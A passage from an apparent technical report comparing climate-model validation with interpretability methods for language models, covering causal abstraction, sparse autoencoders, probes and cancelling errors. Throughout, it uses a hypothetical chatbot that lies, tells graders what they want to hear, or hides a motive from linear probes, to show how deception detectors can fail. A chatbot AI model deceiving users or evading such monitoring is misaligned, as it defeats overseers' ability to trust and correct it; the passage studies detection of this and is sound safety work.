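The problem arises partly because warmer air can hold more water vapour, roughly 7% more for each degree. In a climate 8 °C warmer, air at 80% relative humidity contains about 70% more vapour. A network that takes the amount of vapour as its input then receives values far outside its training data, even though the relative humidity is the same.

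Beucler and colleagues tested this on a simulated planet covered in water. They trained networks in a climate 4 °C colder than today's and tested them in one 4 °C warmer than today's. In the tropics, the average squared error of a network with ordinary inputs rose about tenfold, and further training in the cold climate made its errors in the warm one worse. Replacing the amount of water vapour with relative humidity cut the error by a factor of five to ten. The researchers also replaced temperature with a measure of how buoyant rising air would be, and adjusted the input for evaporation from the surface. With all three changes, the error was within about 25% of the error of a network trained in the warm climate. These inputs did not fully solve the problem of moving a network from the water-covered planet to one with continents.

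Finding such inputs by hand takes expertise and trial and error. *CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025) trains a network to find them. The network converts temperature and water content into new variables and learns to make their distributions similar in the present climate and a climate 4 °C warmer. The mismatch is measured by sorting the values from each climate and averaging the differences between the two sorted lists. Training requires inputs from the warmer climate but not the correct outputs for them. The table gives the share of variance that each method explained, averaged over five outputs.

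| Inputs to the network | Present climate | 4 °C warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and water content | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Variables learned by CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

CERA's advantage over the hand-made inputs depends on the task. The two did about equally well in the warmer climate when Liu and O'Gorman added heating by radiation and predicted only the total effects on energy and water. CERA also lost predictive skill near the surface in the tropics. If the penalty for mismatched distributions is too strong, the learned variables become nearly constant, so they match across the two climates but are useless for prediction.

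A developer could try something similar with a chatbot by collecting conversations from a new group of users, without labeling them, and looking for features whose distributions are similar for the old and new users. But a change in a feature's distribution may be the warning the developer needs. If the new users provoke more lies, a method that forces the "deception" feature to have the same distribution in both groups would hide the increase.

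The results for hand-made inputs and CERA come from offline tests, and Liu and O'Gorman leave online testing to future work. ClimSim-Online, a public benchmark, makes online testing easier by supplying recorded data and software for running a trained network inside a full climate model.

### CliMA and ACE2

Two current projects use machine learning in different ways. The Climate Modeling Alliance (CliMA), which Tapio Schneider leads, keeps the equations of fluid motion and uses data to improve the formulas for small-scale processes. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI, replaces the whole atmospheric model with a neural network that predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then repeats the step to simulate many years.

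ACE2 can run stably for any length of time, and its developers, Oliver Watt-Meyer and colleagues, found that it reproduces the global temperature trend of the past 80 years. But when they changed sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide separately, its responses were not entirely realistic. The two rose together in the historical record, so a model can match the record without learning their separate effects. CliMA is partly protected against this mistake because it calculates carbon dioxide's effect on radiation from physics, but its fitted formulas could still fail in a warmer climate.

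A description can be wrong about causes without the error showing during a long, stable run. Finding the error requires changing one cause while holding the others fixed.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers can make this kind of change very precisely in a neural network, because they can set any activation to any value. Causal abstraction is a theory of how to use such changes to test a description. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat the network and its description as two causal models, in which rules determine each variable from others. A researcher makes an intervention i on the network. One map, τ, translates the network's activations into the description's variables, and another, ω, translates the intervention into a change to those variables. The description is exact if

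$$\tau(\text{network after } i) = \text{description after } \omega(i)$$

for every intervention that the maps cover. Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and then changing the description.

The most common intervention is an interchange intervention, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. A researcher thinks it first computes a + b, stores the result in a certain group of activations, and then adds c.

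To test this, the researcher runs the network with a = 7, b = 4 and c = 5, and records the group of activations, which should represent 11. They then run it with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, and overwrite the same group with the recorded values. The description predicts an output of 11 + 3 = 14. Other outputs would suggest other explanations:

| Output | What the group of activations seems to hold |
|---|---|
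| 14 | a + b, as the description predicts |
| 10 | b + c, which the network then adds to a |
| 16 | The complete sum |
| 6 | Nothing that affects the answer |

Without the intervention, the network correctly answers 6 in all four cases, so testing its answers alone could not tell the cases apart. Intervening with only one pair of inputs may not be enough either. If the recorded run had used 4, 5 and 6, the output after the intervention would be 12 whether the activations held a + b or b + c.

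### Measuring the disagreement

Few descriptions of real networks are exact, so researchers need to measure how wrong they are. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions for which the network and the description give the same output. Other measures use the average or the largest difference between the two.

Geiger and colleagues give an example of a description that rounds two numbers down to multiples of ten before adding them. Its answer should match the true sum rounded down the same way. For 14 + 25 it gives 30, which is correct, but for 18 + 25 it gives 30 when it should give 40. Of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 add up to ten or more and cause this error. The description is right 55% of the time, with an average error of 4.5 and a largest error of 10. A developer making a worst-case claim would have to use the largest error, because an average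 can hide a rare failure.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

A flexible enough translation map can make almost any description pass. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some map makes any given algorithm fit any given network perfectly under interchange interventions, if the following conditions hold:

- the network gives the same answers as the algorithm;
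- the network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order;
- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
- some setting of each layer's activations can produce each possible answer;
- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.

The adding network shows roughly how this is possible. If a, b and c are single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs, each with its own activations. A translation map could be a lookup table that identifies the input from the activations, then calculates a + b as the value of the description's variable. When the researcher changes that variable, the map could be used in reverse to find activations that make the network give the required answer. A similar table would make the same network fit an algorithm that computes b + c first. Both algorithms would pass the tests because of their tables, so passing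 would not show how the network adds.

This matters for safety because different algorithms can agree on every test input. Suppose a chatbot gives truthful answers throughout testing. One algorithm outputs what is true, and another outputs whatever the grader wants to hear. If the graders always want true answers, both algorithms produce the same outputs, and an unrestricted map could make either one fit the network. But the two would give different answers to a user who wanted to hear something false.

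Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm they tried to fit to Pythia, a family of small language models, chooses a name based on the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, the models and the algorithm agreed on 100% of the tests even when the models had random weights and could not do the task, so the map itself must have supplied much of the solution.

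Linear maps gave more believable results. They can only rotate or reflect the activations, so they cannot act as an arbitrary lookup table. In the largest model tested, they came close to perfect agreement only once the model was fully trained, roughly as it became able to do the task. But their scores were sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so a linear map may also learn part of the task.

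Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, but if they allow any map, success is no evidence for the description. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a level of complexity between these extremes.

### Which maps to allow

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the proof but argue that a good explanation should predict what the network will do with untried inputs as well as fit a fixed set of behaviour. A lookup table is unlikely to do this, because it has no entries for those inputs.

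One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports this. The map passed tests on new sentences when the names in them had appeared in its training data, but agreement was low when the names were also new. Holding out a random tenth of the data would not have revealed this problem, because the held-out sentences would contain names from the training data.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a more encouraging result from 2025. Researchers used linear maps to find meaningful variables inside language models that helped to predict how the models would do on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model had to judge whether a price lay between two others, and an altered version might use Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

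Researchers do not appear to have confirmed by intervention any variable that a large pretrained language model stores non-linearly, so linear maps are a reasonable place to start. But some small networks trained to repeat sequences store information non-linearly, using the size of an activation pattern to record a symbol's position. A developer who wants to show that a chatbot has no hidden motive therefore can't assume that such a motive would be stored linearly, particularly if training has penalised every linear sign of it.

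Given these results, the developer should choose the type of map before seeing the scores and repeat the whole search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the copy scores nearly as well as the trained network, the agreement probably comes from the map.

### Testing the measures on systems with known answers

A measure of agreement is hard to test when nobody knows the correct description. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, July 2026) therefore uses ten simulated systems for which scientists already have accepted high-level explanations. The systems include a gas, a population of predators and prey, several electronic circuits and the 6502, an early microprocessor. The paper tests whether more than 30 measures can tell the accepted explanation of each system from deliberately wrong ones.

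Measures that compared only outputs, statistical patterns or the information in a system's internal states were unreliable. Those based on causal abstraction did best, but they differed a good deal from one another. In six further experiments, Méloux and colleagues introduced flaws that appeared only under intervention or did not change the observed behaviour.

| Measure | Flaws detected, out of six |
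|---|---|
| Interchange intervention accuracy | 2 |
| Causal abstraction error, without changing the remainder | 4 |
| Causal abstraction error, with changes to the remainder | 6 |

Causal abstraction error, which Méloux and colleagues introduced, is the average difference between the two sides of the equation for an exact description:

$$\text{error} = \text{average over } i \text{ of } D\big(\text{description after } \omega(i),\ \tau(\text{network after } i)\big)$$

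D measures the difference between two sets of values. This measure can compare intermediate steps as well as final outputs, whereas interchange intervention accuracy compares only final outputs. It can change several variables at once, and its full version also adds random changes to the remainder. If the description is correct, those random changes should have no effect, so any effect increases the error.

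Suppose the adding network really computes a + b + c + r, where r is part of the remainder and is zero on every test input. Every interchange intervention in the earlier example would still give the predicted answer, because both runs have r = 0. Setting r to 5 would raise the output by 5 and show that the description leaves out a cause.

Randomly changing the remainder can push a network into states that it never enters on its own, which made a correct description look worse in one of the six experiments. Random changes can also miss real problems, because networks seem to tolerate random errors better than the errors that sparse autoencoders make. A developer could reduce both problems by also copying the remainder from another real input while keeping the description's variables fixed.

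### How many interventions are enough

For most of the systems, 30 interventions were enough to distinguish wrong explanations from right ones reliably. The number needed depends on how often the wrong explanation predicts wrongly. Thirty random interventions have about a 96% chance of including a failure if the explanation fails on 10% of interventions, but only a 0.3% chance if it fails on one in 10,000.

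Méloux and colleagues confirmed this on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They used a compiler to set the weights of small transformers that sorted lists, so they knew the algorithm exactly. They then proposed a wrong explanation that failed only when the smallest item came first, which happens in one of every ℓ random lists of length ℓ. Detecting the mistake 95% of the time took about 2.5ℓ interventions, or 25 for lists of ten. The number depended on how rare the failure was, not on how complicated the network was.

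This helps with ordinary mistakes in large networks, but rare ones take as much testing to catch as rare behaviour does in the zero-failure tests. A developer could reduce the testing by concentrating on inputs that resemble known failures, but could then no longer read the failure rate directly from the results.

The study also has limits that matter for chatbots. The only transformers it tested had weights written by a compiler, which are much tidier than trained weights. The six experiments tested the kinds of flaw that causal abstraction was designed to find, and the researchers supplied the correct translation map for each system. They warn that their measure does not prevent someone from building an elaborate map to make a bad description pass, so the precautions against lookup tables still apply.

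### Simplified models that work only on familiar data

Dan Friedman and colleagues showed in 2024 that a simplified network can be misleading even when it closely matches the original. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, they trained transformers on small tasks, including checking nested brackets and completing code. They simplified the networks by keeping only a few directions in the activations or by sorting activations into groups, then compared the simplified versions with the originals.

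The simplified versions matched the originals well on data like the training data, and less well on data with new structure. In some cases the original network handled the new data correctly and the simplified one failed. In others the simplified network did better than the original, so it would have made the original look more reliable than it was.

Suppose nearly all the training examples contain brackets nested up to four deep. The directions in which the activations vary most will mainly distinguish depths one to four. A researcher who keeps only those directions loses little on these examples, but may discard whatever the network uses at depth ten. Similarly, a description fitted to a chatbot's everyday conversations could leave out features the chatbot uses only under sustained pressure from an attacker.

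Later results are mixed. When Sutter and colleagues tested translation maps on unfamiliar names, they found the same kind of failure. In the 2025 experiments with linear maps, however, some descriptions remained useful when the task changed. Simplification does not always produce an illusion, but a description's accuracy on familiar data is weak evidence that it will be accurate on unfamiliar data.

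A developer can build this concern into the measure of error. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, define the error over a set of environments, meaning different distributions of the outside influences on a system. They average the error over interventions within each environment and then take the worst environment:

$$\text{robust error} = \max_{\text{environments}} \ \big(\text{average error over interventions}\big)$$

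If the set contains only the test environment, this is the ordinary average. Working in every possible environment would be a much stronger requirement, but nobody could collect enough data to check it. Felekis and colleagues instead include all environments within a chosen distance of the one they observed, so the protection depends on that distance. In the Markov example, the set would have to include environments that move 49% of the probability from state A to state B.

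The method learns linear translation maps for systems in which random influences add to each variable, so it doesn't apply directly to a language model. It also averages within each environment, which can hide one disastrous input. But a developer can use the basic idea now by reporting a description's error separately for each language, topic and type of user, and basing the safety claim on the worst result.

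### The order of the tests

A developer can save effort by starting with the tests that take the least work. Each later test is also easier to interpret if the description has passed the earlier ones.

| Test | What a failure shows |
|---|---|
| Compare the description with recorded activations and behaviour that played no part in fitting it | The description is inaccurate even in familiar conditions |
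| Replace the network's activations with the description's approximation and let the network run | The description leaves out or distorts something the network uses |
| Carry out interchange interventions, checking intermediate steps as well as outputs | The description's variables do not have the effects it gives them |
| Repeat the search on a network with random weights | If the random network scores well, the translation map may be supplying the answers |
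| Change the remainder while holding the description's variables fixed | Something the description ignores affects the behaviour |
| Repeat the earlier tests with new topics, languages and users, and with deliberate attacks | The description works only in some of the conditions that the claim covers |

Replacing the activations is the closest equivalent to an online test in climate science. The developer should let the chatbot write whole answers during this test, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. Measuring only the next token would be like testing a cloud formula for one time step. A small error might make the chatbot choose a different word early in an answer and then write the rest of the answer differently.

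A developer can sometimes keep using a description that fails a test. If a "deception" feature predicts lies but changing it has no effect, the developer may still be able to use it as a warning sign, as long as the correlation holds, but they can't claim that removing it would stop the lies. If the description fails only in Turkish, they can limit the claim to other languages or improve the description with Turkish examples. If they improve it, they need new Turkish conversations to test it again.

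## Telling structural error from badly chosen settings

When a description fails a test, the developer can change either its settings (the adjustable numbers in it) or its form. Changing the settings takes less work and often seems to succeed, because a wrong value in one place can offset a mistake elsewhere. Climate scientists call changing the settings "tuning". Tuning can hide structural error, but they have also found a way to use it to expose such error.

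### Errors that cancel

*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 23 climate modelling centres, 22 of which said they adjusted parameters to obtain properties such as a realistic balance between incoming and outgoing energy. They most often adjust cloud parameters, because the effect of clouds on that balance is uncertain by several watts per square metre. Changing the balance by 1 watt per square metre typically changes a model's global temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 °C, so a modest change to the clouds can compensate for an error elsewhere in the model.

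Two such errors can cancel in the record of past warming and then stop cancelling in the future. Hourdin and colleagues approximate the warming as

$$\Delta T \approx \frac{F}{\kappa - \lambda}$$

F is the extra energy the planet absorbs, κ is the heat the deep ocean takes up for each degree of warming, and −λ is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree. Greenhouse gases increase F, while aerosols, fine particles largely from pollution, reduce it by an uncertain amount. The table compares two imaginary models in a scenario where greenhouse heating later doubles and the aerosols disappear.

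| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Past greenhouse heating (watts per square metre) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Past aerosol cooling | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| κ − λ (watts per square metre per degree) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Past warming | 0.85 °C | 0.86 °C |
| Future warming | 2.7 °C | 3.9 °C |

If Model A is correct, Model B has two errors that nobody could detect from the total past warming. Modellers at GFDL, a US government laboratory, found a similar trade-off. Their CM3 model warmed too little over the 20th century because the effect of aerosols on its clouds cooled the climate strongly. They later got more realistic warming by letting smaller cloud droplets turn into rain, but the size this required was smaller than observations support.

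The surveyed groups disagreed about whether past warming should influence a model's development. It was very important or decisive for 35%, while 30% would not consider it at all. A group that has tuned its model to the temperature record can no longer treat a good match with that record as independent evidence.

A fault in one part of a model can also show up as an error in another part. *Investigating cloud–radiation error compensations stemming from climate model calibration*, by Coulon-Decorzens, Hourdin and Villefranque, examines a radiation scheme that ignores light passing through the sides of clouds, which makes the clouds reflect too little when the sun is low. After the researchers tuned the cloud settings, the model got the amount of sunlight about right by producing too much cloud. Someone who noticed only the excess cloud would probably try to fix the cloud formula, although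 the fault was in the radiation scheme.

Errors in a description of a chatbot can cancel too. Suppose 10,000 test conversations contain 100 lies, and a detector misses 40 of them but wrongly flags 40 pieces of fiction. It flags 100 conversations, the correct total. If users ask for fiction much less often after release, the detector will flag little more than 60 conversations in 10,000, even though the chatbot lies as often as before.

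Cancelling errors can even make an improvement look like a mistake. If the developer teaches the detector to ignore fiction, the detector's estimate for the test conversations falls from the correct 1% to 0.6%. Hourdin and colleagues describe the same difficulty in climate modelling, where a better formula for one process often makes the whole model match observations less closely. The developer can avoid being misled by checking which conversations the detector flags, as well as how many.

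### Fitting one setting to two datasets

Suppose a modeller estimates rain R from cloud water W with the formula R = kW, but the true relationship is R = W². The modeller fits k separately to thin clouds and thick clouds, each time choosing the value that minimises the total squared error.

| | Thin clouds | Thick clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud water W | 1 and 2 | 4 and 5 |
| Rain R | 1 and 4 | 16 and 25 |
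| Best value of k | 1.8 | 4.6 |

No single value of k fits both datasets, so the form of the formula is wrong. Fitting all four points together gives k = 4.3, which works fairly well for thick clouds but predicts more than four times the actual rain for the thinnest cloud. If the true relationship were R = 3W, both datasets would give k = 3, and a modeller using k = 2 would only have the wrong parameter value.

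Larson, Golaz and colleagues, in *Diagnosing Structural Errors in Climate Model Parameterizations*, used this test on a scheme for low clouds, in work that *Elucidating Model Inadequacies in a Cloud Parameterization* reported more fully in 2007. They proceeded as follows:

1. They chose ten parameters to adjust and two quantities to match, the cloud fraction and the amount of cloud water at each height.
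2. They ran the scheme for a single column of air and compared it with a detailed simulation of cumulus clouds near Barbados. An optimizer then changed the parameters to reduce the mismatch.
3. They repeated the fit 400 times from different starting values, because many combinations of parameters worked about equally well.
4. They did the same for stratocumulus, a low sheet of cloud over the ocean, and then for both types of cloud together.
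5. They compared the range of values that each parameter took in the separate fits.

The two ranges overlapped considerably for some parameters but hardly at all for C₇ and C₁₁, which both belong to terms that represent the effects of air pressure on turbulence. The researchers needed the repeated fits to know whether a difference between two values was larger than the ordinary variation between fits.

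They suspected that the scheme needed to take account of how air rises and sinks. Cumulus clouds have narrow, strong updrafts surrounded by broad, weak downdrafts, while the two are more nearly equal in stratocumulus. The skewness S of the vertical wind measures this asymmetry. Larson and colleagues replaced the constant C₇ with

$$C_7(S) = b + (a - b)\,e^{-\frac{1}{2}(S/c)^2}$$

This equals a when S is zero and approaches b as S grows, while c determines how quickly it changes. They treated C₁₁ the same way, which increased the number of adjustable parameters from 10 to 14.

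A formula with more adjustable numbers can usually fit data better, so the researchers also tested the new versions on four cloud cases not used for fitting. In one case, most of the old versions had underestimated the water near the top of the cloud by nearly half, and the new versions matched it almost exactly. Results for the other three cases changed only modestly.

The test showed where the scheme was wrong but not how to correct it. Larson and colleagues offer no theoretical justification for their formula and expect that some cancelling errors remain. The test can also miss an error that affects both datasets equally. If the modeller in the rain example had compared thin clouds from two oceans, k would have been 1.8 both times.

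### Fitting a probe to two kinds of text

A developer could apply the same test to a linear probe for lying by fitting it separately to formal and casual conversations. Suppose an activation x rises when the chatbot lies in formal language and falls when it lies in casual language. The weight on x might be +2 for formal conversations and −2 for casual ones. Fitting the probe to an equal mixture of both could give a weight near zero, so the developer would wrongly conclude that x carried no information about lying.

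The developer could then add a variable t that is +1 for formal text and −1 for casual text, and fit the probe to t × x. The probe's weight would be +2 for both kinds of text. This is like making C₇ depend on skewness, and the developer would need to check it in the same way, on text left out of the fitting, such as legal advice or poetry.

Two probes can have different weights and still give nearly the same scores, because many of the thousands of activations rise and fall together. The developer should therefore fit the probe several times to random halves of the formal conversations, to see how much the weights vary when the kind of text stays the same. They should also test each probe on the other kind of text. A difference in weights matters if it changes the scores there. Even then, the difference may come from the examples rather than the network, for instance if the people who labelled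 the casual conversations had a stricter idea of what counts as a lie.

### Varying all the settings at once

Climate scientists also run one model many times with different settings, which they call a perturbed-parameter ensemble. They can try only a tiny share of the possible combinations. CESM (2026), the group behind the Community Earth System Model, notes that 30 parameters with only two values each give 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion.

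Modellers can use such an ensemble for history matching, which rules out settings that disagree too much with observations instead of looking for the best one. If every setting is ruled out, the form of the model is wrong. In the rain example, suppose the modeller accepts errors of up to 1. Then k must be at most 2 to fit the thinnest cloud and at least 4.8 to fit the thickest, so no value works. If the modeller accepts errors of up to 10, every value from 3 to 6.5 passes and the modeller misses the structural error.

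Choosing the tolerance is difficult because no complex climate model is exactly right. In *Exploration of diverse solutions for the calibration of imperfect climate models*, Peatier, Sanderson and Terray (2024) note that structural errors and the large number of parameters make it impossible to find a version of the model fully consistent with past observations. Roehrig, in a presentation on calibrating the French model CNRM-CM6-1, describes how hard it is to tell a model's structural limits from poor calibration.

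A narrow range of surviving settings is not evidence that the form is right. Howland, Dunbar and Schneider (2021), in *Parameter Uncertainty Quantification in an Idealized GCM with a Seasonal Cycle*, tried to recover a model's settings from data that the same model had produced, so the form was correct by construction. Using seasonal instead of annual averages reduced the error in the settings by up to a factor of ten and narrowed their range by a factor of two to five. More data would also narrow the range for a model with the wrong form. In the rain example, a thousand more measurements of the same thin clouds would only make the modeller more confident that k was 1.8.

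### Agreement among related models

Varying a model's settings cannot reveal what a model with a different form would predict, so climate scientists also compare models from different groups. But these models often share parts. Hourdin and colleagues show four that use the same formula for how fast ice crystals fall through a cloud. If that formula is wrong, all four may agree on a wrong answer.

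If n models have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. With 27 models and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 1.9. Adding more related models hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

In *Causes of Higher Climate Sensitivity in CMIP6 Models*, Zelinka, Myers and colleagues (2020) partly addressed this problem by averaging the models from each centre before testing for statistical significance, which reduced 27 models to 19 data points. They acknowledged that models from different centres can also be related, but said researchers had no settled way to measure independence.

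They studied CMIP6, a generation of climate models that groups around the world ran through the same experiments. Climate sensitivity in these models ranged from 1.8 to 5.6 °C, compared with 2.1 to 4.7 °C in the previous generation, and the average rose from 3.3 to 3.9 °C. The increase in the spread was statistically significant, but the rise in the average was not.

Most of the rise came from low clouds outside the tropics, which thinned or shrank more as the simulated planet warmed, letting in more sunlight. Averaged over the models, the low-cloud feedback grew from 0.09 to 0.21 watts per square metre per degree of warming. Such a small change can have a large effect because climate sensitivity is the heating from doubled carbon dioxide divided by −λ. If the heating is 3.6 watts per square metre and −λ is 1.1, the planet warms by 3.3 °C. Reducing −λ by 0.12 raises that to 3.7 °C.

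*CLUBB-SILHS* reports that CESM2 and E3SMv1, two of the models with high sensitivity, both use the cloud scheme CLUBB, which developed from the scheme that Larson and colleagues tested. This does not mean that CLUBB caused the high sensitivity, but agreement between these two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated ones.

### The hot models

Climate scientists then had to decide how to treat the models that warmed the most, called "hot models". Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) reports that 18% of CMIP6 models had a sensitivity above 5 °C. The plain average of all the models gave 0.2 to 0.7 °C more warming by 2100 than the IPCC's combined assessment, depending on the emissions scenario.

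The Carbon Brief guest article recommends estimating the most likely outcome without models whose warming in response to gradually rising carbon dioxide is outside 1.4 to 2.2 °C. This brings the models' average close to the IPCC's figures but discards 40% of the models, some of which may be the best at simulating other things, such as regional drought. The article still recommends using the hot models to study unlikely but severe outcomes.

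Other scientists object to downgrading hot models, as in the letter by Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022), *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. The argument was still going in August 2026, when Aris (2026) reported in *The world is on track to warm 25% more* on a new method of grading models that favoured the hot ones and put warming under existing policies at 3.25 °C instead of 2.6 °C. Comparing models with past warming is unlikely to settle the argument alone, since Models A and B would both pass that test.

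A developer has a similar choice if one of several descriptions of a chatbot indicates much more deception than the others. Averaging them would treat them all as equally credible, and dropping the outlier would assume that the others hadn't all missed the same thing. But the developer can read the conversations that only the outlier flags and run the network on them again with changes, whereas climate scientists have to wait decades for the outcome.

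### Sparse autoencoders that disagree

Researchers can make an ensemble of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by varying only the random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for one part of the language model Llama 3 8B. Their SAEs had about 131,000 features each, and only 30% of the features were shared across initializations.

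Paulo and Belrose found the same problem in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several types of SAE. SAEs trained with the older penalty on feature strengths were more consistent than TopK SAEs. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the network really uses.

Features that occur together are one source of ambiguity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explains that if two features always appear together in the data, training an SAE to copy the activations cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. For example, if every lie in the training text is also an apology, one feature for "apologetic lie" can reproduce the activations just as well as separate features for lying and apologising can. The difference would matter after release if the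 chatbot started to lie without apologising.

This variation complicates the two-dataset test. If SAEs trained on medical and legal text share 30% of their features, the developer cannot attribute the low overlap to the difference in subject, because two SAEs trained on the same text might share no more. The developer would first have to measure how much repeated runs on each kind of text agree.

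A feature that appears in every run is more credible than one that appears once, but all the runs have the same design and can have the same error. In the earlier example, an SAE that penalises feature strengths turned a true strength of 5 into 4.5. Every run with that penalty would give 4.5, so agreement between runs would not reveal the error.

SAEs can also produce plausible features from an untrained network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on networks with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on an automated test of interpretability as those from trained networks. This can happen because the text itself contains patterns. Even a random network looks up the same list of numbers each time it receives the word "Paris", so an SAE may find a "Paris" feature. The feature has a sensible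 label but is not evidence that the network has learned anything about Paris.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers often explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that can produce the behaviour without the rest. There may be more than one. Suppose a network must answer yes when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. One part of it computes

$$(a \text{ or } b) - (a \text{ and } b)$$

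and another computes

$$(a \text{ and not } b) + (b \text{ and not } a)$$

The network adds the two results and answers yes if the total is above 0.5. Each part alone gives the right answer for all four possible inputs, so a researcher could present either one as the explanation. The two explanations describe different steps, since only the first part works out whether both inputs are 1.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and three colleagues searched systematically for such cases in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. For a single network, they found dozens of circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and individual circuits had several valid interpretations. More than one algorithm also passed causal tests. These numbers may not apply to a language model, but a larger network could have many more alternatives.

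Whether this matters depends on the claim. Either circuit is good enough to predict the network's answers to the four inputs. But a developer who disabled one circuit for deception could leave a second one working. They would have to retest the whole network afterwards, and they would need evidence about the rest of the network to claim that it had no other way to deceive.

### Tracing an error to a component

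Climate scientists trust their models partly because they can sometimes trace a failure to one component and correct it. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this component-level understanding from two weaker kinds. Instrumental understanding means knowing how well a model performs on a test. Statistical understanding means knowing how its outputs depend on its inputs.

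Component-level testing helped researchers find a fault in CESM2, one of the hot models, that the standard CMIP experiments had not revealed. The model's simulation of the last ice age was unstable, unlike its predecessor's. When the researchers restored the older microphysics scheme, the component that represents cloud droplets and ice crystals, the model behaved as expected. They then found and corrected mistakes in the particle concentrations that the new scheme used.

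O'Loughlin and colleagues give another example from machine learning. A neural network for weather forecasting became unstable in forecasts of ten days or more. It used Fourier transforms, which represent patterns as sums of waves, and these treated the Earth as a flat map whose opposite edges meet, which caused problems at the poles. Researchers replaced them with a version designed for a sphere, and the network then remained stable in forecasts of up to a year. They probably would not have found the cause by studying only the network's inputs and outputs.

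Methods that explain a network from its inputs and outputs can also contradict one another. O'Loughlin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 84% of the practitioners interviewed had run into such disagreements in their daily work. In a related online study, 86% of the responses about how to resolve these disagreements were either an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing what to do.

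Even in climate models, understanding individual components has limits. The components continually affect one another, so their effects do not simply add up, and replacing one can change what the others do. Philosophers call this fuzzy modularity.

The problem is worse for a language model. The two CESM2 microphysics schemes were separate components by design, so researchers knew what to exchange. Training produces whatever components a language model has, so researchers must first find them, using methods that may give several incompatible answers. The interventions used in causal abstraction can still provide evidence about individual components. If changing a proposed "deception" component alters how often the chatbot lies, does not change its other behaviour and has the same effect in new kinds of conversation, a developer has more reason to trust the description than if it only scored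 well.

### The hawkmoth effect

Some philosophers argue that even a tiny structural error can ruin a forecast. They call this the hawkmoth effect, after the butterfly effect, in which a tiny error in the starting conditions does the damage. Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley and colleagues made the case in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), with the example of fish in a pond. If x is this year's population as a fraction of the maximum, the model predicts that next year's will be

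$$y = 4x(1-x)$$

The true value, in an equivalent form of their equation, is

$$y - 0.02\,y(1-y)$$

The model is therefore never wrong by more than 0.005 in a single step. But the errors grow when each prediction becomes the input for the next. Starting from a population of 0.3 gives:

| Years ahead | Model | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.097 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

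Frigg and colleagues showed that even when scientists start from a range of populations and predict probabilities, the model can soon give high probability to outcomes that are in fact unlikely. They concluded that scientists should not base decisions on the detailed probabilities such models produce.

Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Eric Winsberg accept in their reply, *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2019), that small structural errors ruin forecasts in some systems, but argue that nobody has shown this to be common. Mathematicians have proved that in many systems some arbitrarily small change to the equations alters the overall pattern of behaviour. This result is much weaker than a proof that most small changes do so, or that they do so quickly enough to matter.

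In the fish example, the model's ten-year forecast is useless, but over a very long run the average population is 0.500 in the model and about 0.498 in reality. A structural error that ruins individual predictions can therefore leave an average almost unchanged. This isn't guaranteed, because a small change to a rule can also alter its long-run behavior. Under the rule rx(1 − x), the population varies irregularly when r is 3.82 and is sometimes between 0.2 and 0.4. When r is 3.83, it settles into a cycle of about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96 and never returns to that range.

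For a chatbot, the comparison applies most directly to the test in which it writes whole answers with a description's approximation in place of its activations. The developer should expect the wording to diverge and should compare how often the chatbot lies with and without the approximation. Similar rates would support a claim about its average rate of lying, but would be much weaker support for a claim about rare lies, since a small structural change can produce an outcome that never occurred before.

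## Looking for behaviour that the description cannot represent

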